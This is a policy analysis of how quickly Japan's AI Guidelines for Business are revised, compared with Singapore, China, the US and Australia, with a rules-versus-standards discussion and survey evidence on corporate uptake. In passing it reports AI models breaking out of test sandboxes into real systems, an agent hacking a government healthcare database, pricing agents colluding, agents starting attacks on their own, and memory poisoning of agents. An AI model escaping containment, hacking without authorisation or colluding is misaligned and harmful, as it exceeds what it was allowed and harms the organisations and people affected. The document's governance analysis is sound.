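The hardest part to revise may be the division into developers, providers and users. At the February meeting, the law professor Shuya Hayashi asked whether periodic checks and audits were enough for agents that change their behaviour while running, or whether companies needed real-time monitoring that could cut the agents off. An official answered that the existing division might put too much responsibility on providers, and that the ministries might need to add a fourth category for companies that operate agents. Susumu Hirano, who chairs the panel, replied that the AI Promotion Act and companies' own arrangements also assumed the three categories. He said that changing them would affect the foundations of Japanese AI governance, but that the panel would have to consider it. A guideline can therefore become hard to change even when no legal penalty backs it, because laws and company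 arrangements come to rely on its structure.

### The cost in length

Adding new technology every year makes the guidelines longer. In its opening remarks at the November 2025 meeting, METI described their content and volume as excessively bloated and linked this to parallel discussions of intellectual property and other related subjects (METI, *Seventh AI Guidelines for Business Review Meeting*, 2025). The appendix to version 1.1 already ran to more than 150 pages.

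Companies and experts had similar complaints. One commenter called the amount of text the biggest problem with the current version, because it made the overall picture hard to grasp. Others found the wording too abstract to apply, or wanted to know where a company of their size should start. Searches of the PDF could also miss terms that ran over a line break. In the company survey, far more respondents knew of the guidelines than used them, although length is only one possible reason.

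Length can also make the advice worse. In February 2026 Hayashi warned that each round of refinement tended to add more risks to the guidelines, which could restrict business too much. He suggested reviewing the entries on risks that had not materialised and giving the rest different weights. An annual process makes additions easy because experts ask for each new technology to be covered, but few people have a strong reason to push for deleting an old paragraph.

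The ministries first responded by planning a short guide for beginners and a chatbot that finds relevant passages, alongside version 1.2. These may well help readers, but they don't shorten the main document.

The October 2026 plan would shorten the guidelines and make them easier to use, mostly by moving text rather than deleting it. Officials want to cut down the seven-page introduction, partly by moving the history of the guidelines to the end. They also want to move the 11 company case studies, which fill pages 73 to 94 of the appendix, to a separate volume. But the plan also adds the new measures for agents and physical AI, and officials want more case studies from small companies and other industries, so the total amount of guidance will probably keep growing.

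Sudo told the February meeting that local governments were asking for more detail, especially on system design and security, because they had to explain their AI projects to local assemblies. At the March meeting he suggested publishing a short booklet alongside the full version. This would suit both readers who want detail and those who want a shorter text, but officials would have to keep two documents up to date.

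### The case for a yearly rhythm

A predictable schedule helps companies. SoftBank told MIC's panel that it uses the guidelines to write internal rules, assess the risks of AI projects, set standards for internal audits and train staff. Each new version may mean changing all of these. The lawyer Takafumi Ochiai added that some of the content had been included in security standards for the financial industry, so a revision can also create work for organisations that never consult the guidelines themselves. Releasing one version every March lets companies and these organisations plan for that work. They could plan with more confidence if the ministries committed to the schedule in advance, but Nagano's account suggests the ministries had not done so.

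The other argument is legitimacy. The official English *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) says that the government involves companies, researchers and consumer groups to make the guidelines effective and legitimate, and that about 100 experts were consulted. Consulting them takes time, but the corrections to the draft on agents show that the time can be well spent.

The legitimacy of the guidelines matters more as they gain practical force. At the March meeting, Kozuka said developers of self-driving cars were very worried about civil and criminal liability (MIC, *Joint Meeting of the AI Network Society Promotion Council and AI Governance Study Group*, 2026). He argued that a developer who had followed socially accepted procedures should not count as negligent, and that the guidelines could help define those procedures. Hirano agreed that the guidelines' recommendations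 could become the standard by which courts judge a developer's care. A mistake in a hurried revision could then expose careful companies to lawsuits or protect careless ones.

This defence weakens the main argument for soft law, which is that guidelines are easier to change than statutes because less depends on them. As courts, regulators and companies come to rely on the guidelines, there is more reason to revise them slowly and carefully, and they lose some of their advantage in speed. MIC officials told the March meeting that the AI Promotion Act had given the guidelines more weight as rules.

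The legitimacy argument also fits the recent procedure less well than version 1.0. The schedule for version 1.2 has no public comment period, and MIC restricted the February draft to panel members. Industry and consumer groups had seats on the panel, so the process was hardly closed, but the ministries had already given up some openness without revising the guidelines any faster.

Both arguments support a full edition once a year, but they don't explain why the ministries stopped making small updates in between. The ministries published version 1.01 in November 2024, seven months after version 1.0, and still produced a full revision the following March.

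## Do other countries revise their AI guidelines faster?

Other countries mostly do not revise their AI guidelines faster than Japan. China rewrites its main AI guideline every September, which matches Japan's yearly schedule. Australia replaced its guideline after 13 months. The United States published its main text in January 2023 and had not finished revising it by August 2026. Singapore is a partial exception. Its main framework dates from 2020, but it revised a separate framework for AI agents within four months of publishing it in January 2026.

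These documents are all voluntary and mostly written for companies in general, so they are reasonable to compare with Japan's guidelines. The table distinguishes rewrites of the main text from supplements, which are separate documents that each cover one technology or use.

| Country | Document | Published | Time since previous document | Kind of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Model framework, first edition | January 2019 | – | – |
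| | Second edition | January 2020 | 12 months | Rewrite |
| | Generative AI framework | 30 May 2024 | 52 months | Supplement |
| | Agentic AI framework 1.0 | 22 January 2026 | 20 months | Supplement |
| | Agentic AI framework 1.5 | 20 May 2026 | 4 months | Revised supplement |
| United States | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | – | – |
| | Generative AI profile | 26 July 2024 | 18 months | Supplement |
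| | Concept note on critical infrastructure | 7 April 2026 | 20 months | First step towards a supplement |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | – | – |
| | Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | 12 months | Rewrite |
| | Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | 12 months | Rewrite |
| Australia | Voluntary AI Safety Standard | 5 September 2024 | – | – |
| | Guidance for AI Adoption | 21 October 2025 | 13 months | Replacement |

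### Rewriting the main text

China's framework comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which drafted the latest version under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that version 1.0 dealt with risks from the technology and its applications, version 2.0 added wider effects such as those on employment, and version 3.0 pays more attention to agents. The basic structure has stayed the same, which probably makes a yearly rewrite manageable.

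TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists "agile governance" among its principles and calls for following trends closely and responding quickly. TC260 still revises the framework yearly, but it seems able to add material late. Version 3.0 describes models that broke out of isolated test environments and entered real outside systems. Anthropic disclosed four such break-ins between 30 July and 9 September 2026, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). If the passage refers to those or similar cases from the summer, TC260 added it only weeks before publication. In Japan's last round, the text was nearly settled six weeks before publication.

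China also relies less on its framework than Japan does on its own. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator, having already issued rules on generative AI, now uses the yearly editions to keep its influence without rushing out more binding law. Wen calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products, so companies have some reason to read it even though it is not mandatory.

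Australia shortened its guidance when it revised it. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed the ten "guardrails" of the 2024 standard into six practices, removed redundant language, and extended the advice beyond companies that use AI to those that develop it. The centre put the detail in a companion document. Japan's ministries have so far planned mostly to rearrange existing text.

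A full replacement can also unsettle readers. In *Australia launches new AI guidance*, the law firm White & Case called the change, which came after only about a year, "somewhat surprising" and asked what it meant for the mandatory guardrails the government had been considering. Companies that had organised their procedures around the ten guardrails would have had to work out how these corresponded to the six practices.

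The American case shows that a voluntary document can also be slow to change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, developed the AI Risk Management Framework through a request for information, several public drafts and multiple workshops, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* overview. NIST calls the framework a "living document", but the first version is now almost four years old.

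In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a notice attached to the framework. AI capability was not the reason given for the revision, which was still in progress over a year later. Reopening a main text can invite disputes that have little to do with new technology, which is one reason to leave it alone and write a supplement.

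### Are supplements faster?

Issuing a supplement did not make the first response to generative AI faster. Japan published its merged guidelines almost 17 months after the release of ChatGPT. Singapore's generative AI framework took 18 months and NIST's profile almost 20, although neither Singapore nor NIST had to change its main text. Singapore moved fairly quickly once it had a draft. Privacy World's *Singapore Publishes Generative AI Model Governance Framework* (2024) records a public consultation from 16 January to 15 March 2024 and publication eleven weeks later. Officials who write a supplement do not have to rewrite old advice, but they still have to learn enough about the new technology to say something useful.

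The agentic framework is better evidence for supplements, mainly because Singapore revised it so quickly. The digital ministry, MDDI, asked for feedback and case studies on the day of the launch in its press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 appeared 118 days later. It incorporated comments from more than 60 companies, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by IMDA, the infocomm and media regulator.

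Singapore's working time was only about seven weeks shorter than the 167 days of Japan's last round. The larger difference is that Singapore started collecting comments immediately, while Japan's ministries waited more than six months. The ministries could copy this part of Singapore's method without issuing supplements.

Version 1.5 made substantial changes. IMDA added a section on the risks of several agents working together, the subject that Japan's ministries largely postponed. Such agents might misread one another, pursue conflicting goals, or do something like colluding without being told to. For example, pricing agents at rival companies could watch each other's prices and converge on higher ones. IMDA also revised its description of industry roles to separate companies that provide platforms for agents from those that build systems or apps.

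A similar change would be harder in Japan, where the AI Promotion Act already depends on the three existing categories of company. Little depends yet on Singapore's agentic framework, a four-month-old supplement, but Singapore may lose some of its freedom to make such changes as companies build their procedures around it.

Companies also supplied examples for the new version. Dayos, a business automation firm, described how it lets an agent handle internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent resolves about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. Officials can collect examples like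 this quickly because the companies have already done the work, but companies are unlikely to volunteer their failures.

The guidelines for testing agents took longer. The ministry said in January that IMDA was developing them, and IMDA released them on 14 October, almost nine months later, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports. The guide recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, since an agent can take an unsafe step and still give a correct final answer. IMDA drew on its testing programme and on consultations with more than 20 industry participants. Some advice requires experience that takes time to gather, whatever the publishing method.

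### What supplements cost in coherence

A Singaporean retailer that wants an agent to handle refunds would naturally start with the agentic framework. That framework builds on the practices in the 2020 edition, so the retailer may need both. The agent probably runs on a generative model, which makes the 2024 framework relevant too. For testing, the retailer could consult the new guide to agents, an earlier one for applications built on language models, and AI Verify, a 2022 government toolkit described in Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. For security, IMDA refers readers to a draft addendum from the Cyber Security Agency.

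The retailer also has to notice where newer advice qualifies older advice. The clearest example is human oversight, where a company that reads only the 2020 edition will miss a correction. IMDA now warns that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale and tend to over-trust a system that has worked well before. It therefore wants companies to adapt the "human in the loop" approach by reserving approval for important steps and monitoring how often staff override the agent and how long they take to respond.

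Japan removed a similar problem in 2024 by merging its three guidelines, but the merged text was very long. Supplements don't reduce the total length, since the agentic framework alone is more than 50 pages, but a company that uses no agents can ignore that one.

China has taken a middle course, with Version 3.0 including a list of risks in the main text and an appendix of about nine pages on managing the risks of agents. This gives readers the general framework and the specialised advice in one place, but the appendix could not be published until September.

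TC260 publishes other documents between editions of its main framework. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes one from 19 May 2026 in *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*. The document covers matters such as personal information and content labelling. It collects existing law and common practice and creates no new rules, so it fits easily with the main framework but adds little that companies could not have found elsewhere.

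### Who advised on agents first

The next table shows the time from OpenAI's release of Operator in January 2025 to the first text that treats agents as a separate subject.

| Country | First dedicated text on agents | Months after Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Separate framework, January 2026 | 12 |
| Japan | Definition, risks and first measures in version 1.2, March 2026 | 14 |
| China | Risk category and appendix in Framework 3.0, September 2026 | 20 |
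| Australia | Advice from the cyber agency and overseas counterparts, by October 2026 | 21 at most |
| United States | No agent profile among the framework's supplements as of June 2026 | More than 16 |

The dates are not perfectly comparable, because other agencies in each country may have published something earlier and the Australian entry is the latest possible date for the first advice. *Letting AI act for you?*, a Dynamic Business news report of 21 October 2026, reports that the cyber agency advises starting small and widening an agent's access as trust builds.

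Japan does better in this comparison than its two rounds of delay would suggest. It was only 68 days behind Singapore, but Singapore began with an organised framework covering the choice of tasks, human responsibility, technical controls and user training, while Japan added scattered measures to existing lists. Japan plans to publish its organised version in March 2027, 14 months after Singapore's.

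The delay may have had little effect on many businesses so far. Dynamic Business cites an Australian survey in which 43 percent of small and medium-sized businesses reported some use of AI between December 2025 and February 2026, while agents remained largely unused. Larger companies and software developers adopted agents sooner, so they had more use for early advice.

Agents can also harm organisations that never chose to use them. Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database, the first known case of AI hacking a government network. In October 2026, members of Singapore's parliament asked whether the country's own systems were ready. The government replied that existing guidelines and regulations applied to agents, but that it was reviewing how to strengthen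 them, even though Singapore already had the most developed framework for agents of any country.

### Warnings after Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview posed a different problem from office agents. Guidance on agents covers how companies should control the AI they use, but a model that is good at hacking endangers organisations that may use no AI. Those organisations need to repair their software and prepare for attacks, and a general AI guideline is an awkward way to reach them.

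The voluntary frameworks did little to address this danger in the weeks after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. NIST released its concept note on critical infrastructure the same day, too early to be a response, and the note only begins work on a supplement. China's 19 May guideline was about ethics and legal compliance. Singapore published version 1.5 of its agentic framework six weeks after the announcement, but its list of main changes includes nothing about defending against the most capable hacking models. The framework does discuss attacks on a company's own agents, such as planting false information in their memory.

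Britain had a quicker channel through AISI and the NCSC. AISI published its test of Mythos Preview the same month, and the NCSC responded to AISI's Zero Energy result the day it came out. A small team can publish a short assessment or warning this quickly because it can report what a model has done without first deciding what every kind of company should do about it.

These documents shorten the noticing and publishing parts of the response lag. Whether they can replace a guideline depends on how much the reader already knows. Organisations have long had advice on repairing known flaws and limiting access to their networks, so a warning about hacking can tell them to do familiar things sooner. There was much less established practice for agents, so a warning that agents are dangerous would not have told a retailer which refunds need human approval. A warning aimed at defenders also doesn't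 tell a model's developer what to do before releasing it.

TC260 published fuller guidance on AI-assisted hacking in version 3.0, 160 days after the Mythos announcement. It says that attackers can now run complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences relying on fixed rules and known samples of attacks may fail. It also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task might start an attack on its own. China and Japan both revise their guidelines once a year. China's look far more responsive because Anthropic happened to announce the model five months before China's publication date and one week after Japan's.

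Singapore set up a taskforce in October 2026 to strengthen its telecommunications and media companies' defences against AI-enabled attacks. AsiaOne reports that the taskforce has more than 20 members and should publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027, roughly 9 to 15 months after Mythos. AISI recently found that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. If that gap holds for Mythos, comparable models would have become freely available between August and November 2026, before the taskforce's guidelines are due.

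## Can a broadly worded goal cover a capability nobody foresaw?

A broadly worded goal can cover a capability nobody foresaw, but companies may not know what the goal requires them to do about it. The best defence of Japan's yearly revisions is that a slow cycle does little harm if a goal such as "ensure safety" applies to a new capability on the day it appears.

Specific rules lack this advantage. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a motorway speed limit with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". The limit is easy to follow and enforce, but it is too high in fog, and nobody wrote it with self-driving lorries in mind. The instruction applies in both cases. In their outline of version 1.2 of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, MIC and METI similarly ask companies to protect AI systems with "reasonable measures based on the technological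 level at the time". As attackers improve, reasonable measures become more demanding without the ministries having to revise the text.

A broadly worded goal moves the work of deciding and drafting from the ministries to the companies, each of which must work out what the goal means for a new capability. Whether this is better depends on how many companies have to do this work and how much damage a wrong answer causes.

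### What it costs to leave the details open

The classic analysis of this trade-off is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow. It distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court or regulator settles afterwards. A standard in this sense is a goal such as "take reasonable care", not a technical specification like the Japanese Industrial Standards.

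Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because someone has to study the problem in advance. They usually take less work to apply, because everyone who acts under a standard has to figure out what it requires, and so does whoever judges them later. A rule therefore saves work when the same situation recurs often, since lawmakers study it once and everybody reuses the result.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a detailed rule on testing AI models takes 500 days of expert work to write, and each company then needs one day to apply it. A goal takes 50 days to write, but each company needs 10 days to interpret it.

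| Companies facing the situation | Total cost of the detailed rule | Total cost of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 505 days | 100 days |
| 50 | 550 days | 550 days |
| 1,000 | 1,500 days | 10,050 days |

The goal is much cheaper when only a handful of frontier developers need guidance, but the detailed rule is cheaper when a thousand businesses are asking the same question about office agents. Rapid change also favours the goal, because a rule has less time to recover its cost. If 10 companies a month face the situation, the rule takes five months to break even. If new technology makes it obsolete after four, officials have to start again before the rule has recovered its cost.

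This calculation leaves out harm. Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. Suppose a clear rule lowers each of five developers' chance of a serious mistake from 3 percent to 1 percent. On average, it prevents a tenth of a mistake across the five. The rule takes 405 more days of work than the goal, so it is worth having if a serious mistake does damage equivalent to more than 4,050 days of work. At $1,000 a day, that is about $4 million, and a single attack on a hospital network could do more damage than that.

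For very harmful capabilities, then, drafting costs hardly matter compared with whether officials or developers are more likely to choose the right precautions. If officials know so little about a capability that their rule requires the wrong precaution, and the chance of a serious mistake rises to 5 percent, the rule is both more dangerous and more expensive than the goal.

Goals are also harder to interpret in new and rare situations. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to so many car accidents that drivers and insurers know fairly well what it means. With a new capability, the first ruling comes after the first serious accident, which may be far too late for some capabilities. Kaplow's standards get their content when somebody judges past conduct, but Japan's AI guidelines may not get a ruling even after an accident, because they are voluntary and no authority judges whether a company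 has followed them. A court might use the guidelines in a negligence case, as members of MIC's panel expect, but until one does, each company can keep its own interpretation.

### When frontier AI needs principles and when it needs rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start with high-level principles for most aspects of frontier AI and move towards specific rules over time, a conclusion that looks favourable to Japan. They recommend this because the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, and developers know much more than regulators. They think a regulator with limited expertise is better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at specifying them in detail.

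But the principles in their proposal are mandatory. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor developers' compliance, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. The proposal needs this oversight because it assumes that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. A company racing its competitors may interpret "safe" in whatever way lets it release its model soonest. Japan's voluntary guidelines adopt the principles without the legal duty or the close oversight, so the argument does little to support them.

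The paper also rejects a single level of specificity for a whole regime. It assesses how specific the requirements should be for each of nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities should stay loosely defined, because the best way to draw out a model's abilities varies by model, and the developer usually knows most about its own model. Reporting to the government can follow quite specific rules, since officials know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Rules on protecting model weights from theft fall somewhere in between, because attacks on AI systems are new but national security agencies have long experience of guarding secrets.

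The right choice between detailed rules and principles also changes over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after concluding that the rules were burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues expect frontier AI regulation to move in the opposite direction. They point out that AI regulators started out knowing less than the industry, unlike nuclear regulators, who knew more because the military had developed the technology.

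The paper lists its assumptions and says more specific rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Evidence since 2024 has weakened one of them, at least for hacking. Government testers assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release, and AISI's simulated networks show whether a model can carry out an attack, so some regulators could now define a useful test. Other assumptions have held up. Outsiders still depend on developers for important facts, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. The risks also still change quickly. If a rule had named one of AISI's early networks as the official test, that test would soon have stopped distinguishing between the leading models.

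The assumption that fits Japan worst is that companies can handle uncertainty about what a rule requires. Japan's guidelines address both frontier developers and small firms that have bought an AI service. The assumption is reasonable for the developers, which can afford lawyers and safety researchers. It is much less reasonable for the small firms, which may need instructions even where a goal is enough for a developer.

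### Japan's principles and a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer plans to release a model shortly after version 1.2 is published. The model can search millions of lines of code and find thousands of previously unknown flaws, which software makers could fix and criminals could exploit.

Of the ten principles in the outline by MIC and METI, safety fits an AI that endangers other people's systems better than security does. The security principle concerns attacks on AI systems themselves. Under the safety principle, companies should analyse risks, take countermeasures, and prevent damage from uses outside the intended purpose, as far as they can control them. That covers criminal use of the model, even if nobody in either ministry had such a model in mind.

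However, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people use it. Read literally, the principle's words about control therefore require less of that developer than of one that keeps its model private, although the open release is more dangerous. A more sensible reading is that developers should think about control before they publish, but a company keen to publish has little reason to adopt that reading.

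Developers of the most advanced systems should also follow the principles from the Hiroshima AI Process. The table shows how these principles and the guidelines' advice for each type of company apply to the flaw-finding model.

| | What the guidelines ask for | What the company must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Study the likely effects in advance; reduce risks before and after release; look for patterns of misuse; report the model's capabilities and limits publicly | What test result should delay the release; who should have access first; how long software makers need for repairs |
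| Provider | Keep to the uses the developer intended; check periodically that customers use the service for proper purposes | How to tell a defender from an attacker; how often to check; whether to warn software makers about flaws that customers find |
| Business user | Follow the provider's instructions; understand the accuracy and risks of the output before using it | Which flaws to repair first, and how quickly; whom to tell about flaws in shared software |

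Two developers could follow the same advice and do opposite things. One might give the model only to the makers of important software for the first three months. Another might remove material about cyberattacks from the training data and publish the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both could show that they had analysed the risk and taken a countermeasure. Schuett and colleagues warn that, under a principle, how much a company does depends on its appetite for risk. When a capability is dangerous, the developer that does too little largely determines the outcome, because criminals will use whichever model is easiest to misuse.

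The provider has a different problem, which is recognising improper purposes. If a company sells security testing based on the model, a bank that wants to check its own website and a criminal who wants to rob the bank can type exactly the same request. The provider could demand proof that the customer owns the website, as professional security testers often do, but it has to think of this itself, because "proper purposes" describes the aim without helping anyone recognise an improper one.

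The advice looks simple for the bank, which mostly has to follow instructions. But the provider writes those instructions and is supposed to stay within the uses the developer had in mind. A bad guess by the developer can therefore affect everyone further down the chain, even if they all follow the guidelines.

A second Japanese document addresses the danger more directly. On 19 December 2025, less than four months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the AI headquarters set up by the AI Promotion Act published its own guidelines. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) reports that they ask companies to identify, assess and reduce the risk that people will misuse AI for unlawful purposes. They also apply to foreign companies that provide AI services in Japan, which is important because the leading developers are foreign. This goal works much as its supporters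 hope, because officials could ask developers to guard against unlawful use without predicting a particular model.

The December guidelines still leave the hardest decisions to developers. They don't define the "appropriateness" they are meant to ensure, and they set no mandatory standards. One suggestion is to put safeguards in the API, the interface through which customers' software reaches a model on the developer's servers. This is useful for a closed model but can't protect one whose weights are public. The developer must also decide how strong the safeguards should be. Clifford Chance notes that the act lets the government take "other necessary measures" against improper uses of AI but doesn't make clear what those measures are. This threat may lead a cautious company to do more, but it doesn't establish how much is enough.

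### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand tried goal-based rules on a large scale and with legal force when it replaced its prescriptive building regulations with a performance-based code, which took effect on 1 January 1993. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* says the purpose was to encourage innovation and efficiency in a large industry and so help the whole economy. The British trade magazine *Building* reports that construction companies had lobbied heavily for the change to cut costs and red tape.

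The code required buildings to keep out moisture, so it covered every new material and design from its first use, as a goal-based rule should. Many builders innovated by fixing smooth, plaster-like cladding directly to timber frames without a drainage gap, and the timber was often untreated. Water that got behind the cladding had no way out, and the frames rotted.

Thousands of homes had the problem before the country dealt with it. Building puts the number at 89,000 between 1992 and 2002, a quarter of all new homes. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion. According to *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, that was the lowest of several estimates and equalled about 6 percent of the country's annual output. The highest, NZ$33 billion, assumed that 110,000 homes would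 cost an average of NZ$300,000 to repair or replace.

The failure became a standard case in the study of regulation, beginning with Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes: The Saga of Leaky Buildings* (2003). The puzzle is why nobody stopped builders from putting up leaky homes for about ten years when the code already forbade the result.

Part of the answer is that few people could see the failure in time. Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley (2013), in *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-based Regulation*, note that local authorities applied the code separately and that feedback between them and the rest of the system was weak. They also argue that the new regime treated uncertainty as ordinary risk. An insurer can price a risk such as fire because it has records of past fires. Nobody had comparable records for new kinds of wall under a new kind of code, and neither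 insurance nor liability law led anyone to identify and price the main causes of the leaks.

Buyers were no better at spotting bad work. An official inquiry, the Hunn report, found that New Zealanders knew more about the pitfalls of buying a used car than of buying a new home, according to the minister Lianne Dalziel, quoted in a 2003 government statement published by Scoop, *Building Review Discussion Paper released*. Companies that buy AI services may be in a similar position, since they can see what a model does for them but not how it behaves when a criminal uses it.

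### Did the goals fail, or the checking?

Earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law itself, as Zuccollo and Hensen report. Defenders of goal-based regulation reply that the goal was sound and that the country failed to verify whether buildings met it. The best evidence for this reply is what New Zealand did next. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the system that replaced the old one in 2004 as more conservative but still performance-based. The Building Act of that year introduced accreditation for the councils that approve building work and licences for people in the trade. Had the government thought that stating goals was the main mistake, it could have gone back to prescriptive rules. (Governments keep policies for many reasons, so its choice doesn't prove the point.)

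The reply is mostly right, but it helps goal-based regimes less than it seems to, because compliance with a goal is harder to verify. An inspector can check that a wall has the drainage gap a prescriptive rule demands, but not that the wall will stay dry for the next few decades. Schuett and colleagues list difficult verification and costly enforcement among the general drawbacks of principles. A government that replaces prescriptive rules with goals therefore needs better inspectors than it had before, and New Zealand didn't have them when it made the change.

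This problem is more serious when failures take longer to show. Schuett and colleagues give car safety as a common example of regulation by broad objectives. Such objectives suit car safety because a crash test reveals a bad design in seconds, before anyone buys the car. In New Zealand, faults in houses showed only after years of rain, when people were already living in them.

Hacking by AI has something in common with both. The ability resembles car safety, since testers can run a model on a simulated network and find out fairly soon whether it breaks in. Safeguards are more like the walls, since they may look sound at release and fail months later when somebody finds a way around them.

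A government could still write a checkable goal for this danger. It could ask, for example, that outside testers be unable to make the released model complete an attack on a particular simulated network. Developers could choose their own safeguards, as makers of electrical appliances in Japan can choose their own designs. But officials could write such a goal only once they knew models were becoming good at hacking. A different kind of danger would need a different test, and until someone built it, companies would have only the broad goal to follow.

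## Do companies follow guidelines they are free to ignore?

Some companies follow voluntary AI guidelines closely, but many don't. In the Japanese government's latest published survey, fewer than half of the respondents had ever used the AI Guidelines for Business, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most companies. The leading AI developers have done more, but they have kept their voluntary promises inconsistently.

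This affects speed because the response lag continues after publication until companies act. The scheduled work on version 1.2 took 167 days. A company that reviews its AI rules once a year could take up to 12 more months to adopt the new text. If a company never reads the guidelines, the lag never ends, no matter how quickly officials draft them.

### What Japan's surveys measured

MIC surveyed companies in autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. The 2024 figures below come from its *Survey on the Adoption of the AI Guidelines for Business* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from results it presented in February 2026.

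| | October 2024 | October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry bodies whose members MIC surveyed | 3 | 5 |
| Responses | 80, from 70 companies | 120, from 112 companies |
| Knew of the guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Shared or used them across the company | 19% | 35% |
| Had used them in work on AI governance | 40% | 46% |

The sample is small and almost certainly makes companies' AI governance look better than it is. MIC sent the survey through bodies such as the Japan Deep Learning Association, and members chose whether to answer. In 2024, 61 percent of responses came from IT and communications businesses. Companies that have never thought about AI governance are less likely to belong to such bodies, and those that do belong are less likely to answer a survey about it.

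Self-selection of this kind can distort the result a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 member companies use the guidelines. If a quarter of the users answer the survey but only 7.5 percent of the others do, 50 of the 110 responses, or 45 percent, come from users, even though only 20 percent of members use the guidelines.

The rise in use from 40 to 46 percent may not be real either. A six-point difference could easily be chance, even between random samples of this size (the 95 percent interval runs from about −8 to +20 points). Chance is unlikely to explain the jump in company-wide use from 19 to 35 percent. But MIC added two industry bodies in 2025, and one of them, the AI Governance Association, runs a self-assessment tool based partly on the guidelines. Its members would be unusually likely to know and use them.

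Another problem is that the survey asked whether a department had *ever* used the guidelines in its work on AI governance, so a company that consulted version 1.0 once in 2024 still counts as a user even if it has ignored every version since. At the February 2026 meeting of MIC's panel, an official acknowledged that the ministry had not defined "use". Asking whether companies knew that version 1.1 had come out would reveal more about the response lag. The 2025 survey did ask this, but the published summary omits the answers.

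Ochiai, the lawyer on MIC's panel, expected the true level of use to be higher than the figures show, because a bank that follows the financial industry's security standards uses some of the guidelines' content, perhaps without knowing it. This is plausible for finance, but it seems unlikely to offset the self-selection, since most of the businesses missing from the sample have no such standard to follow.

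Most companies that use the guidelines turn them into rules of their own. Of the 32 users in 2024, 24 had written or updated internal rules based on them. One respondent in 2025 reviewed its checklist and governance arrangements every time the ministries issued a new version, so a revision probably reaches that company fairly quickly. The internet company LINE Yahoo told the panel in October 2026 that it consults the guidelines when it turns abstract policies into specific internal rules, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

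Companies have made much less use of the ministries' own checklists and worksheets, which come with the guidelines and are meant to help put them into practice. Only seven of the 80 respondents in 2024 had used them, and 37 had never heard of them.

The survey that the ministries opened in October 2026 covers 32 industry bodies and local governments and may provide better figures. The officials' papers for the 30 October meeting still relied on the 2025 results. A broader sample could well produce a lower figure for use, but that would not mean companies had stopped using the guidelines.

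### Why companies hold back

In the 2024 survey, one company that mostly provides AI services worried that following the guidelines might put it at a disadvantage, because many others probably attached little importance to a document with no legal force. Another said that the guidelines raised costs in small trial projects without benefiting either the company or its customer. Each company may be willing to take precautions if its competitors do too, but a voluntary guideline can't guarantee that they will.

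Frequent revision makes the guidelines more work to follow. One respondent complained about having to reconcile them with the company's existing rules, and expected more of this work because the government treats the guidelines as a "living document". This complicates agile governance, because a new version every few months would shorten the ministries' part of the response lag, but some companies might skip versions, which would lengthen their own part.

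A company can also have rules that its staff don't follow. GameBusiness.jp's *AI Usage Rules "In Operation" for 35 Percent of Managers* (2026) reports a November survey of 328 Japanese desk workers about workplace rules on AI in general. Only 35 percent of the managers said their rules were in operation, and nearly half of those with rules could not confirm that people followed them. A ministry relying on a questionnaire has little chance of learning whether staff comply if their own managers can't tell.

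### Pressure without penalties

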